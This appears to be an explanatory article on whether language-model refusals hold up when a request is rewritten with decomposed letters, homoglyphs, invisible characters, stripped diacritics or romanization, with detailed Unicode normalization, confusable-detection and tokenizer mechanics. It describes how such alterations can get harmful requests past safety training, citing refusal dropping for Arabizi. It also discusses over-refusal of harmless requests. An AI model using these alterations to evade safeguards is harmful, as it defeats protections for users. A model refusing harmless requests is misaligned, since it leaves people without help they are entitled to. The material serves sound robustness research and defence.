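# Does refusal survive changes in how a request is written? Diacritics, Unicode variants, look-alike characters and romanized text

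## Why the same request can be written in many ways

Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests for safety reasons. Safety tests mostly use requests in clean, standard spelling, but people often leave out accents, paste in text that carries invisible characters, or type Arabic in Latin letters. These changes keep the meaning of a request roughly the same but alter its surface form, the exact characters that make it up. If refusal depends on surface form, someone who wants harmful help may get it by changing a few characters, and the model will handle requests from people who ordinarily write in nonstandard ways differently from everyone else's.

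### How a model learns to refuse

A model acquires most of its abilities in pretraining, where it learns to predict text across a huge and varied collection of documents. Refusal comes from a later stage, safety training. Developers pair harmful requests with safe responses and train the model to imitate those responses, as Meta did for its Llama 2 models. They also have people compare several responses to the same request, then train the model to make the preferred ones more probable. *SG-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of how far safety training carries over to new tasks and types of prompt, lists common methods for this preference training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Feedback from another AI system can supplement the human judgments (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, *Jailbroken*, 2023).

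These methods give the model examples to generalize from, rather than a list of forbidden topics to look up. Every example is written in some particular way. Developers rarely publish the examples, but most are presumably ordinary, correctly spelled text.

### What the model receives instead of letters

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all software uses, gives each character a number called a code point. For example, A is U+0041 and the Cyrillic letter Ф is U+0424. To save or send a code point, software turns it into bytes, units of storage that each hold a value from 0 to 255. In UTF-8, the usual scheme on the web, Ф becomes the two bytes D0 A4 in hexadecimal (*Code point*, in MDN's reference for web developers), and the euro sign takes three bytes.

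Unicode assigns numbers, called code points, to characters rather than to glyphs, the shapes that a font draws on the screen. The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, gives the letter o as an example. Latin o, Cyrillic о and Greek ο look the same in most fonts, but they have different code points because they belong to different scripts.

Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained fourteen language models that differ only in their tokenizers. Their paper, *TokSuite*, explains how a tokenizer prepares text for a model. The tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, characters or bytes. Each token has an integer ID, which selects a list of numbers (a vector) from a table. These vectors, rather than the written characters, are the model's input. One tokenizer may keep "dogs" as a single token while another splits it into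 "dog" and "s", so the model has to combine the two.

Two requests that look identical on a screen can reach the model as different sequences of integers, and the integers don't encode which characters look alike. If a model treats Cyrillic а like Latin a, either it learned to do so from its training text or an earlier program replaced one with the other.

### Five kinds of variation

The table gives a harmless word for each kind of variation, starting with the one that keeps the most of the original text.

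| Variation | Example | What changes | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precomposed or decomposed letters | Hungarian *világ* ("world") | á is one code point (U+00E1), or a (U+0061) followed by a separate accent (U+0301) | The full text; Unicode counts both versions as equal |
| Homoglyphs | *cat* with a Cyrillic а | U+0061 becomes U+0430 | The look |
| Invisible characters | *garden* with a zero width space inside | One extra code point (U+200B) | The look |
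| Stripped diacritics | Yorùbá *ìgbà* ("time") as *igba* | The tone marks disappear | The base letters |
| Romanization | Arabic مرحبا ("hello") as *marhaba* or *mar7aba* | Every character | Roughly the sound; everything, if the scheme is reversible |

Only switching between precomposed and decomposed letters preserves the encoded text in full. The bytes still differ. In UTF-8, the á of *világ* is C3 A1 in one version and 61 CC 81 in the other. But W3C's *Normalization in HTML and CSS*, a guide from the web's main standards body, explains that the Unicode standard requires applications to treat the two as identical. Software can convert one into the other by a fixed procedure called normalization. Tokenizers differ in whether they do this before the text reaches a model.

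Homoglyphs, or confusables, are characters that look the same or nearly the same. Swapping one for another keeps a word's appearance but changes the character codes that a computer processes, and many such pairs remain distinct after normalization. A person who notices the swap can undo it, so the meaning isn't lost as it can be when an accent is missing.

Invisible characters also usually leave the appearance of a text unchanged, and W3C's *Character Model for the World Wide Web* (2026) warns that users often do not know whether their text contains any. Some of these characters distinguish one word from another. The Persian words for "alone" (*tanhā*) and "bodies" (*tan-hā*) have the same letters in the same order, but the second also contains a zero width non-joiner, which stops the letters on either side of it from joining. A program that deletes all invisible characters turns "bodies"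 into "alone".

Diacritics are marks added to letters, such as accents, tone marks and the dots under some Yorùbá vowels. Removing them can make different words look the same. *Yo-ByT5* (Gali and Muhammad, 2026) lists four readings of unmarked *igba*: calabash, time, garden egg and two hundred. It cites a Yorùbá corpus of about a million words in which 85% of the words carry diacritics and 32% of the unmarked word types have two or more readings. Romanian has the same problem on a smaller scale. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, gives the example of *fată* ("a girl"), which becomes *fata* ("the girl") without its diacritic.

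Context usually tells a human reader which word the writer meant, but it is less clear how well it helps a model. Gali and Muhammad asked gpt-oss:120b, an open model with about 120 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), to restore the missing marks in Yorùbá text. It got 28.42% of the marked letters wrong, compared with 10.14% for a far smaller model they trained for the task. This result comes from one model and one prompt, and a model might understand a sentence without being able to restore its marks. Still, it makes it unsafe to assume that large models can easily fill in missing marks.

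Romanized text is written in Latin letters instead of the language's usual script, and how much information is lost depends on the scheme. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) uses two schemes that differ in this respect. Arabizi, the everyday way of writing Arabic in Latin letters and digits, has no single standard, so the table shows two spellings of one greeting. ITRANS is a defined mapping between Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and plain ASCII characters, so a program can recover the original.

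### Keyboards, copying and habit

Most of this variation has nothing to do with safety. Much of it comes from the keyboard, and hardly anyone chooses which encoding they get. Vietnamese ế, for instance, carries two marks on one letter. Kaplan (2012), in *What's the difference between Tiếng Việt, Tiếng Việt, and Tiếng Việt?*, a post on Microsoft's developer blog, shows three ways to store it: as one code point, as e followed by two marks, or as ê followed by one. The Vietnamese keyboard in Windows produced the third, which matches neither of the standard normalized forms. W3C's *I18N/CanonicalNormalizationIssues* lists five encodings of the capital Ệ and notes that the operating system, the input method and the editor can all affect which one a user gets.

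File systems can also change how characters are encoded. The Eclectic Light Company's *APFS is currently unusable with most non-English languages* (2017) describes how HFS+, the older Mac file system, converted filenames to decomposed form, storing é as the three bytes 65 CC 81. Its successor, APFS, keeps whichever form it receives, according to Apple's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A filename pasted from an old Mac into a chat window may therefore contain different code points from the same name typed by hand. Copying text between websites can also introduce Cyrillic homoglyphs and invisible characters. Maddula's *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) counts these among the ordinary inputs of deployed systems.

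Everyday typing habits also change how a request is written. Yorùbá speakers often leave out diacritics on social media. People typing Turkish on English keyboards write s for ş. Vietnamese writers shorten *không* ("not"), a word that can reverse the meaning of a sentence, to "ko" or "k". Arabic and Hindi speakers routinely write in Latin letters online.

People can also use the same alterations deliberately to get a harmful request past a model, and developers often cannot tell from the characters alone whether a change was deliberate. This makes crude remedies unfair, such as rejecting every message with decomposed letters. That rule would rarely affect most European users, because their keyboards mostly produce precomposed text, according to W3C, but it would block many people who write in other languages daily.

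Models handle nonstandard writing less well in some languages than in others. Altıntaş and colleagues found that noise such as typing errors hurt their models more in other languages than in English. *How Well Do Decision Models Transfer to Vietnamese?* (2026) tested text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, and found that removing diacritics did the most damage of all the alterations it tried. In three of the classifiers, removing them turned between 11.73% and 27.95% of all predictions from right to wrong. Neither study measured refusal, but they suggest that a user who writes without diacritics is at a disadvantage even when safety isn't involved.

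### What it means for refusal to be robust

Let x be a request, and let T be a rewriting that changes the surface form of x and keeps its meaning. Refusal is robust to T when two conditions hold:

- If the model refuses a harmful x, it also refuses T(x).
- If the model answers a harmless x, it also answers T(x).

The second condition is needed because a model could satisfy the first by refusing every message that contains an unusual character. That model would also turn away a Yorùbá speaker asking for a recipe. Refusing a harmless request is called over-refusal, a known side effect of safety training. The survey *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that giving safety feedback more weight often produces models that refuse more and help less.

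Both conditions start from the model's behaviour on the original x, which matters when the model rarely refuses even plain text. Mistral 7B, a small open model in Maddula's tests, gave harmful help on 91% of the plain-text requests. It refused so little already that a high rate of harmful answers to altered text would be almost no evidence that the alteration weakened refusal.

A model can also misread T(x) and write about something else, which neither refuses nor answers the request. This comprehension failure does no harm when the request is harmful, but it is not evidence of safety. When the request is harmless, it leaves the user without an answer.

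The phrase "keeps its meaning" is the least precise part of the definition. The two encodings of *világ* mean exactly the same thing. But *igba* keeps its meaning only if a fluent reader would understand from the rest of the sentence which of the four words the writer meant.

### Why refusal might not carry over

Most later work on this question starts from mismatched generalization, an explanation that Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023. Pretraining uses a larger and more diverse body of text than safety training does, so a model picks up abilities that safety training doesn't cover, including some that involve unusual ways of writing. The hypothesis predicts that when a request is written in a form the model can follow but that is very different from its safety training examples, the model will respond as if the safety training had not happened.

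Wei and colleagues supported the idea with experiments on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, both now long out of date. They used deliberate disguises that change text much more than a missing accent does, so the experiments do not show how wide the gap is for everyday variation. They also argued that scale alone would not close the gap, and might widen it unless developers extend safety training to cover the additional kinds of text a more capable model can follow. But a model that reads altered text fluently might instead represent it so much like the plain version that refusal carries over without extra training, and only measurement can show which happens.

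A lost refusal can have its cause at any of four points between the keyboard and the response:

1. Encoding. The code points differ from the expected ones. A filter that searches for *cat* misses the version with a Cyrillic а.
2. Tokenization. The tokenizer cuts the altered text into different pieces. Many tokenizers break a character that is missing from their vocabulary into single bytes.
3. Reading. The model takes the request for something else, or makes nothing of it.
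4. Triggering refusal. The model can work out what the request means, but the internal process that normally produces a refusal does not start.

Researchers disagree mainly about the last two. Some hold that safety training is tied to the script of its examples, others that the model does not understand the rewritten request, so its safety training does not take effect. Bin Safi tested ten open models of 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that neither explanation fits well. One of them, Qwen3-4B, picked the correct meaning of an Arabizi request from four candidates in 78.5% of trials, compared with 25% expected from guessing. It refused only 5% of the harmful requests in Arabizi, against 94% of the same requests in Arabic script. So the model could often identify the meaning when tested on it, yet rarely refused. Across the ten models, most of the missing refusals were replaced by text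 about something else, rather than by the harmful help that a simple reading of the 2023 hypothesis would predict.

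## Which texts Unicode treats as equal and which only look alike

Unicode has exact rules for when two different sequences of code points count as the same text. The rules cover the two encodings of *világ* but not the Cyrillic а in *cat*, because they depend on which characters the code points represent, not on how those characters look. A separate standard covers look-alike characters, mainly to protect web addresses and other names from imitation. Software that cleans text before a model reads it can use either standard, but neither covers every case.

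### Two kinds of equivalence

The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026), or Unicode Standard Annex 15, defines two kinds of equivalence between character sequences. The stricter kind, canonical equivalence, holds when two sequences represent the same abstract character and should always look and behave alike. The two encodings of *világ* are canonically equivalent, as are the ohm sign (U+2126) and the Greek capital omega (U+03A9), which have separate code points for the sake of older character sets.

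Compatibility equivalence also allows differences in appearance. It links the superscript ⁵ to 5, the ligature ﬁ to the two letters fi, the wide Ａ of East Asian typesetting to A, and the bold, script and sans-serif letters used as mathematical symbols to their plain counterparts.

Normalization turns equivalent sequences into identical ones. It has four standard forms. NFD (D for decomposed) separates marks from their letters, and NFC (C for composed) joins them where possible. NFKD and NFKC do the same but also replace compatibility variants. The K stands for compatibility because C already stands for composed.

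| Text | NFD | NFC | NFKD | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese ế | e, U+0302, U+0301 | U+1EBF | same as NFD | same as NFC |
| Yorùbá ọ̀ | o, U+0323, U+0300 | U+1ECD, U+0300 | same as NFD | same as NFC |
| ẛ, a long s with a dot (U+1E9B) | U+017F, U+0307 | U+1E9B | s, U+0307 | U+1E61 |
| Mathematical 𝖼 (U+1D5BC) | no change | no change | c | c |
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | no change | no change | no change | no change |

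According to the Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* FAQ, ẛ is one of only three characters that have a different form under each of the four types of normalization. The Cyrillic а stays the same under all four. *Stringalign* (Moe and Roald, 2026), a paper on software for checking transcriptions, defines confusables as characters that look alike but that normalization cannot convert to the same code point. The Unicode Consortium's list of confusables also includes some characters that NFKC does merge, such as the mathematical letters.

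### How normalization works

The algorithm has up to three steps. Take ế, which has a circumflex and an acute accent.

1. Decomposition. Unicode's data file splits U+1EBF into ê (U+00EA) and an acute accent (U+0301). It then splits ê into e and a circumflex (U+0302). The program repeats this until nothing more splits, which leaves e, U+0302, U+0301.
2. Ordering. Every combining mark has a number called its combining class. The program sorts each run of marks by class, from low to high, and leaves marks of the same class in their existing order. Both marks on ế belong to class 230, so nothing moves. NFD and NFKD stop here.
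3. Recomposition. For NFC and NFKC, the program works from the start of the text and replaces a letter and a mark with a single character wherever Unicode permits it. Here e and the circumflex become ê, then ê and the acute become ế.

Normalization turns the three ways of storing ế that Kaplan described into the same text, though their bytes differ. In UTF-8, the single code point is E1 BA BF, the fully decomposed version is 65 CC 82 CC 81, and the version from the Windows keyboard, ê followed by an acute, is C3 AA CC 81. But e with the acute before the circumflex is a different text. The two marks have the same combining class, so normalization keeps their order, and recomposition produces é followed by a circumflex.

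Yorùbá ọ̀, with a dot below and a grave accent for low tone, has no single code point. Suppose someone types ò and then adds the dot. Decomposition gives o, grave (U+0300), dot (U+0323). The dot has combining class 220 and the grave has 230, so sorting puts the dot first. Recomposition then joins o and the dot into ọ (U+1ECD), but the grave stays separate because no single character combines it with ọ. The result in UTF-8 is E1 BB 8D CC 80. Yorùbá text therefore contains combining marks even when it is correctly composed.

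NFC would still write ọ̀ as two code points even if Unicode later added a single code point for it, because the Unicode Consortium guarantees that normalized text stays normalized in future versions. Some existing characters never appear in NFC text either. Even the "composed" forms replace the Devanagari letter क़ (U+0958) with क followed by a separate dot.

Unnormalized text can affect language software even when every word is spelled correctly. Gorman and Pinter (2024), in *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs*, found that a standard Hindi corpus contained the word for "flood" in two encodings. They trained a parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, on the corpus before and after applying NFKC. Its score rose from 87.09 to 87.38 out of 100. That is a small gain, but it took only one standard function to get it. (They describe NFKC as joining the dot to its letter. Unicode bars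 this letter from recomposition too, so NFKC separates them, but the two encodings still become one.)

The Unicode Consortium recommends NFC for general text. Much of the web already uses it, and plain ASCII text is the same in all four forms. Moe and Roald also think NFC suits most research, because it makes text compact without altering how it looks. Joining two normalized strings can produce an unnormalized one, for example when the second begins with a combining accent. A program that assembles a prompt from several pieces should therefore normalize the assembled text.

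NFKC changes much more. It turns 10⁵ into 105 and ¼ into three separate characters. It also expands the Arabic code point U+FDFA, which stands for a religious phrase, into eighteen code points. The Unicode Consortium warns that NFKC and NFKD "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text".

### Stripping diacritics

None of the four forms removes accents. To remove them, programmers usually convert text to NFD or NFKD, then delete every character in the category Nonspacing Mark, which holds marks that take up no width of their own. Hugging Face's tokenizers library, which is widely used to prepare text for models, includes this procedure, as Gorman and Pinter note in arguing against the practice.

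Accent stripping turns ế into e, as expected, but it deletes whatever Unicode classifies as a separate nonspacing mark, which often differs from what a speaker of the language would call an accent.

| Original | After stripping | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Yorùbá *ìgbà* ("time") | *igba* | Both tone marks are separate after NFD |
| Vietnamese *Đà Nẵng* (a city) | *Đa Nang* | Đ does not decompose |
| Danish *smør* ("butter") | *smør* | ø does not decompose |
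| Greek νόμος ("law") | νομος | The word for "county", νομός, gives the same result |
| Russian мой ("my") | мои ("my", before a plural) | й decomposes into и and a mark |
| Arabic شمس ("sun") | شمس | The dots on the first letter are part of it |
| Hindi फूल ("flower") | फल ("fruit") | The sign for *ū* is a nonspacing mark |
| Hindi पानी ("water") | पानी | The signs for *ā* and *ī* take up width, so they stay |
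| Thai น้ำ ("water") | นำ ("to lead"), or นา ("rice field") with NFKD | The tone mark goes; NFKD also splits the vowel sign and exposes part of it to deletion |

Unicode treats đ, ø and Polish ł as indivisible letters, although each looks like a plain letter with a stroke through it. The procedure therefore leaves đ unchanged, while people who type Vietnamese without diacritics usually write d. Gorman and Pinter describe a more aggressive method that uses the official character names. It replaces ł ("Latin small letter L with stroke") with l ("Latin small letter L") because the first name begins with the second.

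Stripping diacritics from Arabic removes the optional vowel marks but keeps the dots that distinguish consonants. Writers of Arabic and Hebrew mostly leave out vowel marks except in religious and teaching texts, so a test that adds them creates an unusual version of the text. Stripping can still damage ordinary Arabic, because the letter أ decomposes into ا and a small mark above it, which is then removed.

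Removing accents damages Hindi and Thai most, because their vowel signs are ordinary parts of words. Whether a sign is removed depends mainly on its position. Signs above or below a consonant generally count as nonspacing marks and are removed, so Thai ดี ("good") loses its only vowel. Korean has no accents to remove, but NFD splits each syllable block into its component letters, and the model receives the text in that form unless the program converts it back to NFC.

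A test that runs one stripping function over several languages therefore changes the text differently in each. In Yorùbá the result resembles how many people write online, but in Hindi it contains words that nobody would write. Refusals in Hindi could then fall just because the request had become unreadable to the model.

### Spoofed domain names

Look-alike characters first attracted attention as a way to fake domain names. Early fakes used 0 for o or 1 for l. Internationalized domain names, which people can register in their own scripts, gave imitators many more letters to choose from. In 2002 researchers demonstrated the risk by registering a version of microsoft.com with a Russian с and о.

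At first, the danger from look-alike domains was mostly potential. Holgers, Watson and Gribble (2006), in *Cutting through the Confusion*, recorded nine days of web traffic from 828 machines in a university computer science department and searched for registered domains that resembled the sites people had visited. They found 399, but nobody in the department had visited any of them. Only 12% of these domains used characters from outside the Latin alphabet, and most look-alike sites only showed advertisements. However, few browsers handled international names well at the time, and one computer science department is not typical of web users. A later study, reviewed in *ShamFinder* (2019), found many spoofed domains aimed at non-English brands.

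Browser makers responded by controlling how these names appear. Each internationalized name also has an ASCII version, called Punycode, that begins with "xn--". A browser can show this version when the name looks suspicious. Firefox's developers chose to show a name in its own script if all its characters came from one script or from a permitted combination. According to Mozilla's *IDN Display Algorithm*, they hoped that people who knew a script would recognize near-duplicates within it.

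The rule did not catch names that imitate Latin letters while staying entirely within another script. In *Phishing with Unicode Domains*, Zheng (2017) describes registering a version of apple.com in which every letter of "apple" was Cyrillic. Chrome, Firefox and Opera displayed it as if it were the real address. Chrome's developers fixed the problem about two months after Zheng reported it. Firefox's developers declined to fix it, arguing that software cannot detect such names and that registrars should deal with them.

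Google says Chrome now shows a name in Punycode if all its letters are Cyrillic look-alikes and its ending, such as .com, is not one that hosts many Cyrillic names. Chrome also compares each name with a list of popular sites. Google is wary of adding more checks, because warnings on too many addresses would make the web worse for people who read addresses in non-Latin scripts.

### Comparing strings by their appearance

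Chrome's comparison with popular sites uses a procedure from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), also known as Unicode Technical Standard 39. The procedure relies on a data file that maps each character to a prototype, a character or sequence that stands for its shape. Cyrillic с maps to Latin c, for instance, and œ maps to o followed by e. To compute the internal skeleton of a string X, a program does the following:

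1. Convert X to NFD.
2. Remove "default-ignorable" characters, a class that includes zero width spaces and joiners.
3. Replace each character with its prototype. A character without an entry is its own prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

Two strings are confusable if their skeletons are identical. For example, the Latin *paypal* and *pаypаl*, which has two Cyrillic а's, both have the skeleton *paypal*. If the text contains right-to-left characters, the program first puts them in the order a screen would display them.

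Unicode's test for look-alike strings gives a yes or no result and doesn't measure how similar two strings are. To keep the test simple, the Unicode Consortium made it transitive: if X matches Y and Y matches Z, then X matches Z. This produces some matches that most readers would reject. For example, dotted i and the Turkish dotless ı match because they look identical when an accent is placed above them. As a result, Turkish *kır* ("countryside") matches *kir* ("dirt").

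A skeleton is useful only for comparing texts. The data file maps m to rn, 1 to l and 0 to O, so the skeleton of "room 101" is "roorn lOl". The consortium likens skeletons to hash codes, which programs use for matching and never display, and says skeletons are unsuitable for normalizing text. Skeletons can also change between Unicode versions, so a stored one may go out of date.

### Detecting mixed scripts

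Skeletons need a second string to compare with. Mixed-script detection examines one string on its own. Unicode lists the script or scripts in which each character appears. If A(c) is that set for a character c, the resolved script set of a string is the intersection

R = A(c₁) ∩ A(c₂) ∩ … ∩ A(cₙ).

The string is mixed-script if R is empty and single-script otherwise. Digits, punctuation and other shared characters count as belonging to every script, so they never empty the set. The sets also include whole writing systems such as Japanese, which lets a word combine hiragana and katakana, the two Japanese syllabaries, without appearing mixed. The Unicode Consortium illustrates the method with several versions of one word:

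| Version of *Circle* | Resolved script set | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, all Latin | Latin | Single-script |
| СігсӀе, all Cyrillic | Cyrillic | Single-script |
| Сirсlе, with three Cyrillic letters | Empty | Mixed-script |
| Circ1e, with the digit 1 | Latin | Single-script |
| C𝗂𝗋𝖼𝗅𝖾, with mathematical letters after the C | Latin | Single-script |

The mathematical letters pass because Unicode classes them as shared symbols, even though a reader sees Latin letters.

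Unicode also classifies confusable pairs by their script sets. Single-script confusables share at least one script. The standard's example is the Croatian *ljeto* ("summer"), which a writer can begin with l and j or with the single character ǉ. Mixed-script confusables, such as the two versions of *paypal*, share no script. They are also whole-script confusables if each string is single-script, as with Latin *scope* and the all-Cyrillic *ѕсоре*. Zheng's imitation of apple.com is a whole-script confusable, so a check for mixed scripts could not stop it.

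### What each tool misses

The next table shows the result of applying each tool to one example of each kind of change. The skeleton column shows the result when a program has the original string to compare with.

| Change | NFC | NFKC | Mixed-script detection | Skeleton comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| é as two code points | Restores é | Restores é | No alarm | Match |
| *paypal* with Cyrillic а's | No effect | No effect | Alarm | Match |
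| *scope* all in Cyrillic | No effect | No effect | No alarm | Match |
| *Circle* in mathematical letters | No effect | Restores plain letters | No alarm | Match |
| *garden* with a zero width space | No effect | No effect | No alarm | Match |
| *igba* for *ìgbà* | No effect | No effect | No alarm | No match |

In *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap*, Nemecek, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured these tools on ordinary sentences in 40 language varieties and 24 scripts. They were studying watermarks that hide a signal in text by swapping characters for look-alikes, and wanted to know which swaps each tool would undo. NFKC removed 96% of the pairs that differ only by compatibility, but left 93% of the pairs from different scripts. It missed some of the compatibility pairs because Python's normalization library used an older version of Unicode that lacked the newest characters, so keeping the library up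 to date is part of the defence.

To compare languages, they counted how many hidden bits the available swaps could store in an average character. A character with k interchangeable forms stores log₂ k bits. English averaged 4.78 bits per character, including spaces, which is equivalent to a geometric mean of about 27 forms. Khmer averaged 0.57 bits, or about 1.5 forms. Mixed-script detection, at the strictness level on which Chrome bases its check, left 94 to 98% of this capacity in Latin, Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. Most of the swaps available in English are compatibility variants, which never set off the detector. Because the scale is logarithmic, a 6% loss of capacity in English still removes roughly a sixth of a typical character's forms, so the detector is more effective than the percentages suggest.

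The same detector left only about 65% of the capacity in South and Southeast Asian scripts, where look-alikes mostly come from related scripts. NFKC showed the opposite pattern, leaving 77 to 91% in those scripts, which have few compatibility variants, and 55 to 61% in Latin-script languages. A team that tests its defences only in English could therefore misjudge how well they work in Bengali.

Skeleton comparison can find only the look-alikes on its list, which people compiled from fonts and submissions. The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that the complex scripts of South and Southeast Asia need special attention. It gives the example of the Tamil word *shri*, which can begin with either of two letters and look the same on common platforms, but the data files don't handle the match. The low count for Khmer may therefore be partly due to missing entries. Missing entries can't explain the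 whole gap, though, because counts of compatibility variants, which come from a systematic table, differ just as sharply between scripts.

The order in which a program applies several tools matters, because they can replace the same character differently. The software developer paultendo, in *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, found 31 characters for which NFKC and the confusables list give different replacements. NFKC replaces the old long s, ſ, with s because it is a form of that letter, while the confusables list replaces it with f because it looks like f. So *ſun* becomes *sun* under NFKC but has the skeleton *fun*. The difference is usually harmless in a security check on usernames, since either method flags the odd character, but a program meant to recover the intended word needs to produce *sun*.

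### Why running text is different

Technical Standard 39 is about identifiers, which are strings that name one particular thing, such as a domain name or a username. The system's operator can limit which characters an identifier may contain, and a person whose choice is rejected can pick another. The Unicode Consortium states that excluding a character from identifiers doesn't affect its use in general text. A message to a chatbot is general text, and its writer may have no other normal way to spell its words.

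People mix scripts in ordinary writing. A Russian speaker may write *IT-компания* ("IT company"), with a Latin abbreviation and a Cyrillic noun. A detector that looks for mixed scripts in each run of characters between spaces, as Nemecek and colleagues' did, would flag it. Checking whole sentences would cause more false alarms, because it would also flag any Russian sentence that names a foreign product in Latin letters.

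Chrome can compare an address with a list of popular sites, but there is no equivalent list of sentences that a user might be imitating. Comparing single words with an English dictionary wouldn't solve this, because the Russian word сор ("litter") has the same skeleton as English *cop*, and both are real words. The consortium warns that its tests for confusables flag many legitimate strings for this reason. The ending of a domain name can help show which script is plausible, but in a message that evidence has to come from the surrounding words.

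Odd characters also get into innocent text from other software. Nemecek and colleagues write that in April 2025 the education company Rumi reported narrow no-break spaces (U+202F) in long answers from two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. Some people took the spaces for a hidden watermark, but OpenAI said they were a side effect of training. Anyone who pasted such an answer into another chatbot would have unknowingly sent characters that look like an attempt to disguise the text.

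Deleting every invisible character is unsafe because it damages words in several languages, not just the Persian for "bodies". The Unicode Consortium gives another Persian pair that differs only by a zero width non-joiner (U+200C). The letters noon, alef, meem, heh, alef and yeh mean "names of", but with a non-joiner after the heh, they mean "a letter". The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" also needs a non-joiner between its k and s to be correct. In Sinhala, the *Sri* of *Sri Lanka* needs the opposite character, a zero width joiner (U+200D), to give its letters their proper combined shape.

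The default rules for identifiers have excluded the zero-width joiner and non-joiner since Unicode 15.0. If a system allows them, the consortium recommends accepting them only in certain positions. A non-joiner may separate two letters that would otherwise connect, as in Persian. Either character may follow a virama, the sign that removes a consonant's built-in vowel, as in Malayalam and Sinhala. A program that cleans prose could use the same conditions, but they are not exact. In Tamil, most of the sequences they permit look the same with or without the invisible character.

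These characters are common enough that a cleaning program will encounter them. Nemecek and colleagues found at least one of the four invisible characters they studied already present in the text of 22 of their 40 language varieties, although this affected their watermark detector only in Khmer. Gorman and Pinter cite research showing that the vocabulary of mT5, a multilingual language model, contained neither the joiner nor the non-joiner. They presume that an earlier cleaning step had removed both from its training data, which left the model poorly equipped for languages such as Malayalam and Sinhala.

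## How tokenizers split altered text and how well models read it

Many tokenizers do not normalize text, so two encodings of the same word can reach a model as different tokens. How much this harms reading depends on the model. Small models often fail to understand altered text, while some large ones can solve a maths problem split into single letters.

### Byte-pair encoding

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds long tokens out of frequent short ones. Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, describe the version that starts from bytes. Developers run these steps on a large sample of text before they train the model:

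1. Write the text as bytes. The vocabulary starts with the 256 possible byte values.
2. Count how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs.
3. Make the most frequent pair a new token, and replace the pair with it throughout the text.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary is large enough.

This produces an ordered list of merges. To tokenize new text, the tokenizer converts it to bytes and applies the merges in the same order. Foroutan and colleagues give an example with two merges, b + a and then ba + b. The table shows the result of applying them to the string *babab*, and to the same string with a Cyrillic а (bytes D0 B0) as its second letter.

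| Stage | *babab* | With one Cyrillic а |
|---|---|---|
| Start | b, a, b, a, b | b, D0, B0, b, a, b |
| After b + a | ba, ba, b | b, D0, B0, ba, b |
| After ba + b | ba, bab | b, D0, B0, bab |

Swapping one letter doubles the number of tokens. It also changes the token for the letter before it, because "b" can no longer merge with "a".

Most tokenizers cut text into chunks before merging, roughly at spaces and where letters meet digits or punctuation, and merges cannot cross these cuts. *llama vocab*, the tokenizer source code of llama.cpp, a program for running open models on ordinary computers, lists the cutting patterns of many models. The pattern for Grok 2 treats a word as a run of letters with at most one other character in front. Unicode does not class combining marks as letters, so if the á in *világ* is decomposed into an a and a combining accent, the pattern cuts the word into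 *vila* and a chunk containing the accent and the g. It also cuts the ordinary Hindi word पानी ("water") before each of its two vowel signs, which are combining marks too. The pattern for one of LG's EXAONE models allows marks after a letter and keeps both words whole.

### Characters missing from the vocabulary

A tokenizer that starts from bytes can represent any text. Others start from characters, and their vocabularies may lack rare ones. Byte fallback solves this by adding the 256 byte values to the vocabulary. Once no merges remain, llama.cpp converts any piece of text missing from the vocabulary into one token per byte. A missing Cyrillic letter becomes two tokens, and a missing Devanagari letter becomes three.

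A tokenizer without byte fallback has to use an "unknown" token for text it cannot match. Altıntaş and colleagues found that the tokenizer of mBERT, an older multilingual model from Google, replaces the whole Turkish word *ineğin* ("the cow's") with one unknown token. The code in *llama vocab* for this type of tokenizer does the same. If it cannot match part of a word, it discards the tokens it has already found for the rest. The model then receives no information about which word was there.

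### One word in four forms

Google's ByT5 tokenizer turns every byte into a token and does not normalize text, so its output follows directly from the UTF-8 encoding. The table shows *világ* in four forms.

| Form | ByT5 tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Precomposed á | v, i, l, C3, A1, g | 6 |
| Decomposed á | v, i, l, a, CC, 81, g | 7 |
| Accent stripped | v, i, l, a, g | 5 |
| Cyrillic і (U+0456) for i | v, D1, 96, l, C3, A1, g | 7 |

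A byte-level BPE tokenizer starts with the same byte sequences and then merges what it can. The tokenizer of Qwen 3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, is configured to apply NFC normalization first. With this step, the precomposed and decomposed forms produce identical tokens, but the stripped and Cyrillic forms still produce different ones.

Altered spelling doesn't always produce more tokens. According to Altıntaş and colleagues, the tokenizers of GPT-4o and Gemma 2 split the Turkish word *ineğin* into ine, ğ and in, but split the misspelling *inekin* into ine and kin. Gemma 2's tokenizer splits *saatteki* (roughly "in the hour") into sa, atte and ki. It splits the misspelling *saatdeki* into saat, de and ki, which are the actual parts of the word, starting with *saat* ("hour"). In English, a typo more often breaks up a word that has its own token. For example, GPT-4o's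 tokenizer keeps *doctor* whole but splits *doctro* into doct and ro.

### Which tokenizers normalize text

Altıntaş and colleagues list the normalization setting of each of their fourteen tokenizers:

| Setting | Tokenizers |
|---|---|
| None | ByT5, BLOOM, Comma, Gemma 2, GPT-2, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2, mBERT, Phi-3, Tekken |
| NFC | Aya, Qwen 3 |
| NFD | TokenMonster |
| NFKC | XGLM |

A tokenizer without normalization can have separate tokens for the precomposed and decomposed forms of é, and the model must learn from its training text that they mean the same thing. Any of the three normalization settings removes this problem.

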